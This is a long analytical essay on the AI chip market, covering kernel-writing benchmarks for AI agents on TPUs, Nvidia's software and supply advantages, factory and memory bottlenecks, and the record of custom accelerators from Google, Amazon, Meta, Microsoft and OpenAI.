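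*JAXBench* (Tschand, Hong and colleagues, 2026) did measure speed, on Google's Trillium TPU. Its 50 workloads, 17 of them from real models such as Llama and DeepSeek-V3, were sized to keep the chip busy. Gemini 3 Flash, a small model, had up to 144 attempts at writing a Pallas kernel that would run faster than XLA's code.

| Method | Workloads solved | Average speed relative to XLA |
|---|---|---|
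| Separate attempts, no feedback | 13 of 50 | 1.01 |
| Feedback from errors and timings | 32 of 50 | 1.18 |
| Feedback and TPU documentation | 48 of 50 | 1.28 |
| Documentation and a structured search | 45 of 50 | 1.36 |

The averages are geometric means that count a failure as 1, because an engineer can keep XLA's version. Documentation improved correctness the most, raising the share of attempts that worked from 6 to 37 per cent. A chip maker can therefore make AI much better at programming its hardware just by documenting it well.

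A stronger model helped too. On five of the workloads, Gemini 3.1 Pro with documentation reached 3.8 times XLA's speed, while Flash reached 1.6 times with the same method. One of the five was a common form of attention for which Google also has a kernel written by an expert, which was 3.9 times as fast as XLA's. Flash's best kernel was 2.7 times as fast as XLA's, and Pro's was 4.5 times as fast.

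But experts still did much better on some of the hardest kernels. For attention over many conversations of different lengths, which a busy chatbot runs constantly, the expert's version was almost seven times as fast as XLA's, and Flash never produced a correct version. Tschand and colleagues did not try Pro on this kernel. They also used only one chip, so their results don't cover communication between chips, where Sun and colleagues found the worst silent error.

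Engineers are already combining AI with expert knowledge. *Exploiting Native Hardware Heterogeneity* (2026), from an Amazon-supported programme at UCLA, used an AI agent to optimise a Trainium kernel but added constraints from human experts.

### What Huang and Dylan Patel think remains

In their April interview, Dwarkesh Patel suggested to Huang that AI would soon let every hyperscaler write its own kernels, leaving Nvidia to compete on specifications and price. Huang replied that Nvidia has assigned an "insane" number of engineers to the AI labs, and that they often make a model or kernel 1.5 to 3 times as fast. He compared a GPU to a Formula One car, which most people can drive but few can push to its limit. Nvidia also uses a lot of AI to write its own kernels.

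A twofold gain in speed matters more than most differences in chip prices. If a lab's work would cost $100 million on GPUs and $80 million on custom chips, doubling the GPUs' speed with Nvidia's help would cut the GPU bill to $50 million and make GPUs the cheaper choice. But if engineers or AI could double the custom chips' speed too, their bill would fall to $40 million, again 20 per cent less than the GPU bill. Huang's argument therefore depends on Nvidia's engineers finding gains that nobody can find on the custom chips. Google and Amazon know their own hardware just as well as Nvidia knows its GPUs, and Gemini beat an expert on an attention kernel, which suggests that such knowledge is becoming less scarce.

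Dylan Patel told Sequoia that AI's skill at coding has at least partly undone Nvidia's software advantage. He thinks the remaining lock-in comes mostly from open models designed to suit GPUs, which tie even companies with no interest in CUDA to the hardware. Basile and colleagues' warning about the TPU's full speed supports this. An AI agent can write a better kernel for a matrix of an awkward size, but it can't change that size without altering the model.

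The lock-in Patel describes would weaken if labs that use other chips released good open models. He noted that Google could create the same advantage for TPUs by publishing really good open models.

### Which buyers can leave

*From GPU to TPU with Coding Agents* (Sun et al.) cites a Google system of AI agents that was 6.4 to 8 times as fast as people at moving models from an older framework to JAX. The next table applies an eightfold saving to the earlier example, in which the other chip cuts the computing bill by 20 per cent.

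| Case | Engineering a year | Checking a year | Smallest bill worth moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | $1.6 million | $0.4 million | $10 million |
| AI makes engineering eight times cheaper | $0.2 million | $0.4 million | $3 million |
| The same, but models change twice as often | $0.4 million | $0.8 million | $6 million |
| AI makes checking eight times cheaper too | $0.2 million | $0.05 million | $1.25 million |

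Frontier labs gain the least independence, because they could already afford to switch chips. OpenAI made its own version of PyTorch long ago, and Anthropic uses three kinds of chip. AI still lets these labs adapt to a new chip sooner, which makes their threats to leave Nvidia more convincing and makes it easier for Anthropic to leave Google or Amazon.

AI frees medium-sized companies from software lock-in if they have roughly 30 to 100 GPUs' worth of steady work, fairly standard PyTorch models and tests they trust. They can rent TPUs or Trainium instead of designing a chip. Companies that sell access to open models can do the same for one or two popular models, if the models' dimensions suit the new chip.

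Fast AI progress helps less if a company runs only a few GPUs or switches to a new open model every month. It would have to repeat the checks each time for a small saving, while the new model probably works on GPUs from the first day. Companies that combine AI with simulation, or need to run the same software in a data centre and a robot, would have to replace many more of Nvidia's libraries.

The argument that wide diffusion protects GPUs depends on the assumption that only giant buyers can afford to switch to other chips. If AI makes checking code as cheap as writing it, a company with little more than a dozen GPUs could afford to switch too, and a market with thousands of buyers would protect Nvidia much less.

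## Scarce factory capacity and memory

A company whose software runs well on any chip still has to get the chips. Even an excellent chip design is of little use without a factory that has room to make it. Nvidia, Google and Amazon all depend on the same few factories, which in 2026 could not make enough chips for everyone.

### From wafer to powered building

TSMC makes accelerators by printing many copies of a chip on a wafer, a disc of silicon, and then cutting them apart. Nvidia's Rubin, Google's Ironwood TPU and Amazon's Trainium3 all use TSMC's 3-nanometre process. So do Graviton, Amazon's ordinary server processor, and many of Apple's phone chips.

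In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, an early 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Dylan Patel estimated that a gigawatt of Rubin systems takes 55,000 wafers from the 3-nanometre process, 6,000 from an older process and 170,000 wafers of DRAM, the type of memory used in HBM. At Nvidia's figure of 400,000 GPUs per gigawatt, one 3-nanometre wafer is enough for about seven GPUs and their share of the other chips in the rack, and each GPU uses more than two-fifths of a DRAM wafer.

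The finest patterns require machines that print with extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), which only the Dutch company ASML makes. A 3-nanometre wafer goes through such a machine about 20 times, so the 55,000 wafers for a gigawatt of computing need 1.1 million passes. Memory and other chips bring the total to about 2 million. One machine handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90 per cent of the time, which gives about 590,000 passes a year. Supplying a gigawatt a year thus takes about three and a half machines. Together they cost about $1.2 billion, compared with $50 billion for the gigawatt of computing. ASML builds about 70 machines a year.

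The next step, packaging, joins the processor to its memory stacks. A few years ago it held up the whole industry. Huang told Dwarkesh Patel that suppliers had since doubled their capacity several times and that packaging was in "fairly good shape".

Memory has become harder to get. Phone and PC makers used to buy most of the world's chips, and AI companies grew partly by taking over the factory capacity that made them. Dylan Patel thinks little of that capacity is left to take over. He expected memory makers to double or triple their prices again, although TSMC was not raising its own.

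Finally, the chips need a building with electricity. Power was Google's main bottleneck in late 2025, but a few months later Dylan Patel said it had more data-centre space than TPUs to put in it. A data centre takes less than a year to build, and Amazon has managed it in eight months, while a chip factory takes two or three years. Huang thinks energy will take longer to solve. Patel and Huang could both be right, since a company can finish a building in months and still wait years for enough electricity.

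### Who gets the wafers

TSMC does not publish how it divides its output, so the available figures are estimates. Dwarkesh Patel, using numbers from SemiAnalysis, said Nvidia would have around 70 per cent of TSMC's 3-nanometre capacity by 2027. In his interview with Huang, *TPU competition, why we should sell chips to China*, Patel cited the same firm's estimate that AI as a whole would take 60 per cent in 2026 and 86 per cent in 2027. These figures leave about 16 per cent for all other companies' AI chips in 2027.

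If all designs did the same work per wafer, Nvidia's rivals would then supply 19 per cent of the new AI computing made on this process. If the rivals' designs did 25 per cent more work per wafer than Nvidia's, their share would rise only to 22 per cent. To match Nvidia's total, they would need to do 4.4 times as much work per wafer as Nvidia.

Dylan Patel explains Nvidia's large allocation mainly by timing. Nvidia placed non-cancellable orders earlier than Google or Amazon, which both had trouble with delayed chips. TSMC also checked whether other suppliers had enough circuit boards and memory to turn the wafers into finished systems, and found that Nvidia had arranged for both. TSMC would rather give Amazon wafers for Graviton than for Trainium, because demand for ordinary processors like Graviton grows more slowly but more steadily.

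Google partly caused its own problem. By Dylan Patel's account, it raised its TPU orders several times within six weeks in the third quarter of 2025, largely to supply Anthropic. Demand for Google's own AI products then surged, and it asked TSMC for still more. TSMC replied that it was sold out and could add perhaps 5 to 10 per cent for 2026. People at Google DeepMind were dismayed that the company had sold so many TPUs to a competitor. Patel inferred this account from data on wafer orders and data centres, and he admits that the narrative is his own.

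Google also gets capacity through Broadcom, while Amazon secures some directly. Dylan Patel says that Google, Amazon and AMD have all reserved supply, so Nvidia has not shut them out. Exact shares are harder to find. Dylan Patel, who sells such data, did not give a figure when Dwarkesh Patel asked how many gigawatts Google would have by the end of 2027.

### What Nvidia has reserved

Nvidia's commitments to suppliers were $50.3 billion for the quarter to October 2025, according to the company's figure, reproduced by Boardroom Alpha. A year later the total was $390 billion, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026). The table compares the commitments with Nvidia's data-centre sales in the same quarter.

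| Quarter ending | Supply commitments | Multiple of the quarter's data-centre sales |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $50.3 billion | 1.0 |
| January 2026 | almost $100 billion | about 1.5 |
| July 2026 | $279 billion | 3.1 |
| October 2026 | $390 billion | 3.6 |

Nvidia's $279 billion in supply commitments consisted mainly of long-term memory contracts with Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, according to *엔비디아, 공급망 확보 약정 386조원…"주로 메모리 조달* (정, 2026), a report for the Korean news agency Yonhap. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion* puts memory at 57 per cent of the total.

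Judging by its October margin, Nvidia spent about $29 billion in the quarter making what it sold. Commitments of $390 billion would cover more than three years at that rate, or about two if sales grow by 75 per cent next year, as Nvidia forecasts. Some contracts run much longer. Kress said on the November earnings call that the supply agreements extend through the end of the decade, according to *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026).

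Nvidia is also paying for factories to expand. *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* (Uko, 2026) describes billion-dollar deals with six suppliers for packaging, testing, optical parts and substrates, the layered boards that carry power and signals to a packaged chip. In November Nvidia announced that Kinsus, a Taiwanese substrate maker, would increase the capacity it dedicates to Nvidia to more than 3.5 times the present level. Production should begin in the second half of 2027 and reach full volume in the third quarter of 2028.

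### Does reserving supply create more of it?

Dwarkesh Patel asked Huang whether Nvidia's real protection was that it had locked up scarce components for years, so that a rival with a good accelerator could not get the parts to build it. Huang agreed that the commitments were hard for anyone else to match, but said suppliers build new capacity for Nvidia because they know it can sell whatever they make. He spends much of his time telling their chief executives how large the market will be, and he credited Micron with investing early as a result.

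A chipmaker with many independent buyers can safely order more factory capacity than one with a single buyer. Suppose a company that makes chips only for itself expects to need 100 units of computing, with a standard deviation of 50. If it wants about five chances in six of using everything it orders, it can commit to only 50 units. Now suppose a seller has twelve equal customers who together expect to need 100 units. If their needs are independent and each is proportionally as uncertain, the standard deviation of the total is 50/√12, or about 14 units, and the seller can commit to 86 at the same odds. The effective number of final owners among Nvidia's customers is roughly a dozen, so its broad market may have helped it to order more, and sooner, than Google did.

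But customers' demand for AI computing is linked. If investors lost confidence in AI, most of the twelve would cut their orders at the same time, and Nvidia would have to find a use for far more wafers and memory than any rival.

The Kinsus agreement supports both Huang's account and the one Dwarkesh Patel put to him, because it adds capacity that might not otherwise exist and reserves it for Nvidia. Rivals can sign similar contracts and pay for factories of their own over two or three years, but supply is nearly fixed within a single year, so wafers that go to Nvidia are unavailable to Google.

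How long the barrier lasts therefore depends on how fast suppliers can grow. Huang said that none of the bottlenecks lasts longer than two or three years, and that even EUV machines are easy to make more of once there is a clear sign of demand. Dylan Patel disagrees about the machines. He expects ASML to make 80 in 2027 and only slightly more than 100 a year by 2030, even if it expands aggressively, because its own suppliers of lenses and light sources need years to grow.

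His figures still allow a lot of growth before then. By 2030 the world should have about 700 EUV machines, enough for 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year if they made nothing else. That is ten times what he expected the United States to add in 2026. He thinks EUV will become the main limit in 2028 or 2029, so until then Huang may well be right that more orders bring more chips.

### Why sales reveal little in a shortage

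When customers can't get enough computing, weaker chips sell too. Dylan Patel puts the cost of owning and running Nvidia's H100, a Hopper GPU, at $1.40 an hour over five years. Had newer GPUs been plentiful, he would have expected its rent to fall to about $1 an hour in 2026 and $0.70 in 2027. Instead, some AI labs agreed to rent it for two or three years at as much as $2.40 an hour. The same H100 could now run a much better model and produce more text than before, and customers would pay more for that text.

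Suppose two chips each cost $1.40 an hour, but one does 30 per cent less work than the other. The next table shows what their owners earn at different prices for an hour of the better chip's work.

| Price of the work | Profit on the better chip | Profit on the weaker chip |
|---|---|---|
| $2.40 | $1.00 | $0.28 |
| $2.00 | $0.60 | none |
| $1.40 | none | loss of $0.42 |

At a price of $2.40, both chips make money, and their makers can sell as many as the factories produce. The difference in quality affects only the owners' profits, which outsiders rarely see. Once supply catches up and competition drives the price towards $1.40, nobody will want to buy the weaker chip.

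MBI Deep Dives argues that while computing is scarce, a customer will probably sign with whoever has some to offer, so GPUs, TPUs and Trainium can all do well. Nvidia's doubled revenue therefore does not show that its GPUs are better value than TPUs, nor do Anthropic's large orders show the reverse. Direct tests, such as SemiAnalysis's comparison of cost per token, are more informative.

### Google's rented GPUs

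During the shortage, Google agreed to rent Nvidia GPUs in xAI's data centres through a contract with SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. Tech Times' *Google Will Pay SpaceX $920 Million A Month For Nvidia GPU Capacity* (2026) reports that the contract covers roughly 110,000 chips from October 2026 to June 2029. The monthly price works out at about $11 an hour per chip, which matches the figure Dylan Patel reported. ServerNews' *Google будет выплачивать SpaceX ежемесячно $920 млн за аренду чипов NVIDIA* (2026) reports, citing SpaceX's filing with the American securities regulator, that the price also covers other components.

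That works out at about $11.50 per GPU per hour, or about $30 billion over the 33 months. Before the shortage, GPUs rented for about $12.5 billion a year per gigawatt, or $3.60 an hour each at Rubin's density. Google is paying about three times that rate.

Google could have signed this contract even if it prefers TPUs. Dylan Patel's explanation is that TPUs suit Google better but TSMC can't make enough of them. Another possibility is that Google wants the GPUs for cloud customers whose software already runs on them, which is how Huang explains most hyperscaler purchases. The contract's terms are consistent with both explanations. Either way, the price doesn't measure how much better a GPU is than a TPU, because Google could not have bought another 110,000 TPUs at short notice.

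The rent for a chip depends heavily on when a company signed its contract. Google will pay about $276,000 for the use of each GPU. SemiAnalysis estimates that Anthropic pays Google about $70,000 for each Ironwood TPU under a 2025 contract. Ironwood is nearly as fast as a Blackwell GPU, so differences between the chips explain little of the fourfold gap, though the contracts may also differ in length and in what they include.

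### Is the shortage easing?

By November 2026 there were only slight signs of it. In August, Kress forecast that demand would double while sales grew by 70 per cent. If supply matched demand in the current year, it would cover 85 per cent of demand in the next. The higher sales forecast in November raises that to 87.5 per cent, provided expected demand has not risen too. The forecasts come from Nvidia, and its customers have a reason to ask for more than they need when they expect to receive less than they ask for.

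Kerravala reports that hyperscalers put Rubin systems into production in about a month, half the time the first Blackwell systems took. But costs are still rising, and Shilov reports that this led Nvidia to revise its pricing for the next financial year. Memory makers' ability to raise prices suggests that they have little stock to spare.

The main counterevidence is Dina's report that Huang privately worried that he had ordered too much. Nvidia then raised its supply commitments by another $111 billion in one quarter, which suggests that the worry did not last or that Nvidia valued the reserved capacity more than it feared a surplus.

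Much of the new capacity will arrive in 2027 and 2028. Huang's two to three years, counted from his April interview, would end between spring 2028 and spring 2029. Dylan Patel expects EUV machines to become the main limit in that same period, so one shortage could follow another before customers can choose freely between chips.

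## How Google's, Amazon's and other custom chips have fared

Google and Amazon have each put more than a million custom accelerators into data centres. Meta and Microsoft have achieved much less after years of work. OpenAI's chip is promising, but the company has only test samples so far. Some other companies have abandoned their designs.

### Google's TPU

Google began using TPUs in its own data centres in 2015 and has rented them to cloud customers since 2018. It doesn't publish how many it buys, but Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the supply of AI chips, has made a rough estimate of its spending from the accounts of Broadcom, its main design partner. Broadcom sold $12.2 billion of AI chips in its 2024 financial year. It said that custom accelerators made up 65 to 70 per cent of such sales, or $8 billion to $8.5 billion, and the rest were network chips. Meta, the other main customer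 for accelerators, reported spending about $1 billion with Broadcom, which leaves $7 billion to $7.5 billion for TPUs. A similar calculation gives about $12 billion for 2025.

The number of chips depends on which generations Google bought. Epoch AI estimates that Google pays about $4,100 for a Trillium TPU, $6,000 for the older but larger v5p and $12,000 for an Ironwood. In 2025, $12 billion would have bought 2.9 million chips if all were Trillium, or 1 million if all were Ironwood. Since Ironwood entered production only in the second half of the year, the actual number was probably around two million.

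These purchases made Google the largest owner of AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, ahead of Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, according to Epoch AI. Google uses TPUs to train and run its Gemini models, and for most of its other AI products.

Until recently, outside customers could only rent TPUs from Google's cloud. Under a 2025 agreement for a million Ironwood TPUs, Anthropic is buying 400,000 of them outright to run outside Google's data centres. In April 2026 Anthropic announced another deal with Google and Broadcom, for several gigawatts of TPUs. The eighth generation, the TPU 8t and 8i, is only now arriving.

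### Amazon's Trainium

Amazon bought the chip designer Annapurna Labs in 2015 and began renting out its first AI chip, Inferentia, in 2019. Trainium2, launched in late 2024, was the first of Amazon's AI chips to add much to its computing capacity. Estimates of how many older chips Amazon added in 2024 range from 200,000 to a million, but each was only about 30 per cent as powerful as a Trainium2.

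In February 2026 Amazon said that more than 1.4 million Trainium2 chips had "landed". A month earlier, Epoch AI had estimated 2.5 million, partly from satellite pictures of two campuses that Amazon had built for Anthropic. Epoch AI then corrected its figure, which had been nearly 80 per cent too high. The error shows how uncertain even careful outside counts of custom chips can be.

Trainium3 became generally available in December 2025, and by April customers had reserved nearly all of the supply, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). In its results that month, Amazon (2026) reported receiving more than 2.1 million AI chips in the previous 12 months, over half of them Trainium. Millward's *Amazon Q3 Earnings* (2026) reports that in October Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said the company was installing an AI accelerator about every 14 seconds.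 That is 2.25 million a year, so the yearly number of chips has hardly grown. Amazon's computing capacity has grown faster, because a Trainium3 has nearly twice the peak speed of a Trainium2.

Amazon's revenue figures are harder to interpret because they combine Trainium with other chips. In February, Amazon said that Trainium and its ordinary processor, Graviton, had a combined annual revenue run rate of more than $10 billion. By April the figure was above $20 billion, but it now included Nitro chips, which handle networking and security in Amazon's servers. Some of the apparent doubling in under three months may come from this wider definition. In July the run rate passed $25 billion, according to *AWS chip business passes US$25 billion run rate* (Chen, 2026). Amazon also said in April that the chip business would earn about $50 billion a year if it stood alone.

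Contracts give a better idea of demand for Trainium. By April customers had committed to spend more than $225 billion on it. Anthropic had secured up to 5 gigawatts of Trainium capacity and OpenAI about 2 gigawatts, starting in 2027. Dylan Patel estimates that each gigawatt costs just under $10 billion a year. At that rate, those 7 gigawatts would cost nearly $70 billion a year, and $225 billion would pay for a little over three years of full use. Commitments for Trainium and Graviton together were more than 20 times as large in October as a year before, according to *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026), a Chinese report on Amazon's earnings call.

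So far, customers have had to use Trainium in Amazon's own cloud. Jassy said in July that there was a "real chance" of selling it elsewhere, and in October he announced that Amazon intended to do so in late 2027. TechSpot's *Amazon will sell its Trainium AI chips directly to customers* (2026) reports that he expects this to become a multibillion-dollar business. EconoTimes' *Amazon Tests Trainium in Third-Party Data Centers* (2026) reports that Amazon is already testing the chips in data centres it does not operate and plans to offer complete systems.

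Those tests matter because, as Huang told Dwarkesh Patel, with most home-built systems "you have to be your own operator". If Amazon makes Trainium as easy for others to run as Nvidia's systems, it can compete to supply neoclouds, national projects and businesses with their own servers. But it will have no outside sales before the end of 2027.

### Meta, Microsoft and abandoned chips

Meta uses its MTIA chips internally, mainly for the models that rank posts and advertisements. It announced the first one in 2023, after abandoning an earlier inference chip that had done badly in a small trial. Reuters reported in 2025 that Meta had responded to the failed trial by ordering billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia GPUs in 2022.

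Meta now uses its MTIA chips regularly, but it makes far fewer chips than Google or Amazon, so Epoch AI leaves MTIA out of its totals. Meta spent roughly $1 billion with Broadcom in 2024, about a seventh of what Google spent on TPUs.

Microsoft announced its first Maia accelerator in November 2023. The Information reported in June 2025 that the next version was at least six months late and that mass production had slipped from 2025 to 2026. Microsoft introduced the Maia 200 in January 2026. If GPUs improve by 60 per cent a year, a custom chip that is six months late loses about a fifth of its performance relative to them. Marvell has worked on both Maia and Amazon's Trainium, according to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026), so access to an experienced design partner does not explain why Maia and Trainium have fared so differently.

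Shan, Xie and Nanos (August 2026) wrote in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, that neither Meta's nor Microsoft's custom chip programme had got off the ground. That is too harsh if it means that Meta does not use its MTIA chip, but it fairly describes both companies' place in the market, because neither has reduced its dependence on GPUs nearly as much as Google has.

In August 2025, Tesla disbanded the team behind Dojo, a computer it had designed to train driving software, although Dojo's custom chip was already in use. Tesla had presented the chip in 2021. Elon Musk said it made no sense for the company to split its resources between two very different chip designs, so Tesla decided to concentrate on the chips it was developing for its cars and robots. In January 2026, Musk said that work on a third version of Dojo would resume.

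Huang told Dwarkesh Patel that companies had cancelled many ASICs, but he gave no names or numbers. Companies rarely announce a cancellation, so nobody has a reliable failure rate. Even so, of the six companies in this section, only Google and Amazon have deployed more than a million chips. A company that judged its chances by the TPU's record would be far too optimistic, even if it had as much money as Microsoft or Meta.

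### OpenAI's Jalapeño

OpenAI announced its first chip, Jalapeño, in June 2026. OpenAI (2026) said that it and Broadcom took nine months to get from initial design to tape-out, when a finished design goes to the factory. A leading-edge chip usually takes two to three years to get that far, according to HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip*. OpenAI credits its own AI models with speeding up parts of the work. Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months* adds that Broadcom brought existing technology for turning a design into silicon, packaging the chip and connecting it to a network.

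The nine months cover only part of the project. Shan and colleagues count about 16 months from the first hiring in mid-2024 to tape-out in November 2025. The factory then had to make the chips, and engineers had to test them and correct the design. The following table combines their dates with OpenAI's.

| Stage | Date |
|---|---|
| OpenAI starts hiring the team | mid-2024 |
| The nine months begin | about February 2025 |
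| Tape-out | November 2025 |
| Engineers start work on the first chips | about May 2026 |
| A revised version is in the factory | August 2026 |
| OpenAI's target for first deployment | end of 2026 |
| Factories make most of the planned chips | end of 2027 |

The project should take nearly three and a half years from the first hiring to large-scale production. The nine-month design stage is less than a quarter of that, but its speed let the designers wait until 2025 to decide on a chip that will enter service in quantity in 2027, about two years later.

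By early December 2026, no one had publicly reported that OpenAI had begun using its Jalapeño chip to serve customers. In June, OpenAI planned to use it for customers' queries later in the year, according to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026). But in August, Shan and colleagues wrote that OpenAI had only engineering samples and would have nothing more for some time. OpenAI could still meet its target with a small installation, but that would barely reduce its need for GPUs.

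The early test results are very good for a first chip. On several open models, Jalapeño produced more tokens per megawatt than any Nvidia, AMD or Google chip that SemiAnalysis tested. It also did more work per megawatt than Rubin did in results that Nvidia and the neocloud CoreWeave published in July, at about the same cost per token. OpenAI supplied the figures, and SemiAnalysis analysts checked benchmark runs in person at OpenAI's laboratory. The tests used single requests and did not include the long, many-step conversations that agents produce. Those conversations put more strain on memory and on the software that manages requests.

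These results weaken the argument that only a company with Google's long experience can design a competitive accelerator, but they don't yet show that OpenAI can make such a chip reliably in large numbers. OpenAI says it has agreed with Broadcom to deploy 10 gigawatts of accelerators and networks. Its existing and planned Nvidia computing totals about 12 gigawatts, so custom chips would supply nearly half of the combined capacity if both plans go ahead in full. OpenAI still mostly uses Nvidia's chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*.

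### Is the growth "100% Anthropic"?

Huang said in April 2026 that the growth of both TPUs and Trainium was "100% Anthropic". If he was right, the success of the two leading custom chips is weak evidence of what other buyers will do.

He was close to the truth about Trainium at the time. Epoch AI estimated that the two campuses Amazon built for Anthropic had about a million Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, nearly three-quarters of the total that Amazon later reported. Epoch roughly guessed that Anthropic's share of all Trainium2 chips was between 60 and 90 per cent. Amazon used some of the rest for its own services, such as its Alexa assistant and Bedrock, which hosts AI models.

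OpenAI's contract will make the claim less accurate in future. OpenAI has about 29 per cent of the 7 gigawatts that it and Anthropic have secured. Amazon has invested heavily in both labs, so neither contract is a pure test of the chip's merits. Two customers are not a broad market, although Bedrock lets many smaller companies use Trainium without choosing it.

The claim is wrong for TPUs. Google was already spending at least $7 billion a year on them in 2024, and its spending rose by about two-thirds in 2025, mostly before Anthropic could have received any of its million Ironwood TPUs. Part of that rise may have been for Anthropic, which already rented some TPUs. But according to Dylan Patel, Google's own needs were also growing, and TSMC couldn't keep up.

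Huang was right that one customer can transform the TPU business. At Epoch AI's price of $12,000 each, a million Ironwoods cost Google about $12 billion, as much as it spent on all TPUs in 2025. Without Anthropic, Google's own demand would have kept the programme growing, but sales of TPUs to other companies would still be small.

Meta may become another large TPU customer. The Information reported in November 2025 that Meta was discussing a deal worth billions of dollars to rent TPUs and later install them in its own data centres. A large purchase by Meta would be better evidence against Huang's view than OpenAI's Trainium contract, because Google has no investment in Meta comparable to Amazon's in OpenAI, and Meta could afford almost any chip.

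### Why published market shares disagree

Estimates of custom chips' share of the market range from less than a tenth to nearly half, depending on what they count. A rough reconstruction for 2025, based on Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, shows how the same purchases can produce such different estimates. *AI Chip Sales* measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, calculated by dividing a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by that of an Nvidia H100. An Ironwood counts as about 2.3 H100s, and a Trainium2 as about two-thirds of one.

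The table rests on several simplifying assumptions:

- Nvidia's data-centre revenue was about $194 billion in the year to January 2026. Leaving out networking, at the 15 per cent or so that it had made up in the first nine months, gives $164 billion.
- Nvidia's average GPU sold for $36,000 and had the speed of 2.2 H100s, which fits a year in which it sold mostly Blackwells and some Hoppers.
- Google paid an average of $5,000 for a TPU, which had the speed of one H100.
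- Amazon received 1.1 million Trainium2s and paid $4,000 for each.

| Chips bought in 2025 | Units | Capacity in H100-equivalents | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GPUs | 4.6 million | 10 million | $164 billion |
| Google TPUs | 2.4 million | 2.4 million | $12 billion |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 1.1 million | 0.7 million | $4.4 billion |
| Custom chips' share | 43% | 24% | 9% |

Custom chips make up a large share of units because a typical one is smaller and slower than a typical GPU. Their share of spending is small because Nvidia's price includes a gross margin of about 75 per cent. Google pays Broadcom a margin on a much cheaper chip, while Amazon does most of the design work itself and pays its partners less. The custom chips would have cost about $51 billion instead of $16.4 billion at Nvidia's average price for the same capacity.

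The estimates of TPU and Trainium numbers could easily be wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, which would put custom chips' share of capacity anywhere from 17 to 32 per cent. The total also leaves out AMD, Huawei and the smaller custom programmes. Peak speed is a fairly good guide to a chip's value for training but a worse one for inference, which often depends more on memory bandwidth.

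In May, Tom's Hardware reported a forecast that servers with custom chips would make up 27.8 per cent of AI server shipments in 2026, with their shipments growing by 44.6 per cent while those of servers with GPUs grew by 16.1 per cent. These figures imply that custom chips had about 24 per cent of shipments in 2025. But server shipments are a poor measure of computing power, because one server can hold eight accelerators and another 72. They are also a poor guide to Nvidia's sales, since its data-centre revenue more than doubled in the year to October 2026.

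Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), from an investment firm, counts the chips that AI papers mention and finds Nvidia's in about 91 per cent of cases. This is good evidence of which hardware researchers know but poor evidence of where the world's AI runs, because most academics can easily get GPUs, while the labs that use TPUs and Trainium most heavily publish few details of their work.

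Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* attributes chips to their owners rather than their users, so TPUs count as Google's and Trainium as Amazon's even when Anthropic is using them. A survey of Anthropic's computing would attribute the same chips to Anthropic, so adding the two estimates would count them twice.

Broadcom's accounts can also give a misleading picture of custom-chip sales. Its AI revenue includes network chips, many of which connect other companies' processors, and its custom-chip revenue excludes Trainium, for which Amazon uses other partners. Broadcom's chip sales have grown rapidly, however. It sold about $20 billion of AI chips in its 2025 financial year and $20.8 billion of chips of all kinds in the quarter to August 2026.

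### Have custom chips replaced GPUs?

So far, custom chips have mostly grown alongside GPUs. Amazon is the clearest example, because it buys large numbers of both. Its CEO, Andy Jassy, said in October 2025 that Amazon was still buying "a lot of Nvidia", according to CRN's *Amazon CEO Explains Layoffs, Buying ‘A Lot Of Nvidia,’ AI Chip Innovation* (2025). In the year to April 2026, more than half of the AI chips Amazon received were its own Trainium chips. Yet that month it announced plans to deploy more than a million Nvidia GPUs, and in August it agreed to install two million more. Google has the most successful custom chip and still rents 110,000 Nvidia GPUs from SpaceX.

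Custom chips replace GPUs for some work. Google would need millions more GPUs if it had no TPUs, and Anthropic would need many more if it could not use TPUs and Trainium. At Nvidia's prices, the custom chips of 2025 would have cost $51 billion, nearly a third of what Nvidia earned from GPUs that year. That is roughly the most Nvidia could have lost in sales. The real loss was probably much smaller, because Nvidia would have struggled to make GPUs equivalent to another three million H100s, and Google and Amazon would have bought less computing at those prices.

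The forecasts suggest that custom chips will gain share while GPU sales continue to rise. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" on equipment and buildings in 2027 than the $220 billion it planned for 2026. Suppose a company buys a million accelerators one year and two million the next, while custom chips rise from 50 to 60 per cent of its purchases. It buys 800,000 GPUs in the second year, up from 500,000. If its total purchases stayed at a million, the same change would cut its GPU purchases to 400,000.

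## What a slowdown in AI progress would do

In December 2026, AI models are still improving quickly and demand for AI chips is not slowing. Dylan Patel told Sequoia that the cost of running a model of a given quality falls about sixtyfold a year. Wheatley reports that Nvidia expects revenue of $130 billion in the quarter to January, about 90 per cent more than a year earlier. A slowdown could mean that models stop changing, that GPUs stop getting much better, or that demand for computing grows more slowly.

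### If models stop changing

The most specialized chips would gain the most from a slowdown. In the earlier example, with a disruptive change every five years on average, a chip that could run only one kind of model was useful for 42 per cent of its service life. It would have to be 2.4 times as fast as a GPU of the same cost during that time to do as much work over its life. If models never changed, it would only have to be as fast as the GPU.

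A programmable chip such as a TPU gains less from a slowdown, because it loses only part of its speed when models change. In the earlier example, its average output would rise from 71 to 80 per cent of a GPU's. But even that would cut the break-even volume from 224,000 chips to 100,000.

Companies would be slow to believe that such a stall would last. Suppose a company considers every rate of disruptive change in models equally likely. After T years without such a change, the chance of another t years without one is T/(T + t). A new chip needs seven years without one, two before it enters service and five in use. The company would put the chance of that at 30 per cent after three years without a disruptive change, and at 50 per cent after seven. A frontier lab could act sooner, since it knows what its own researchers are working on.

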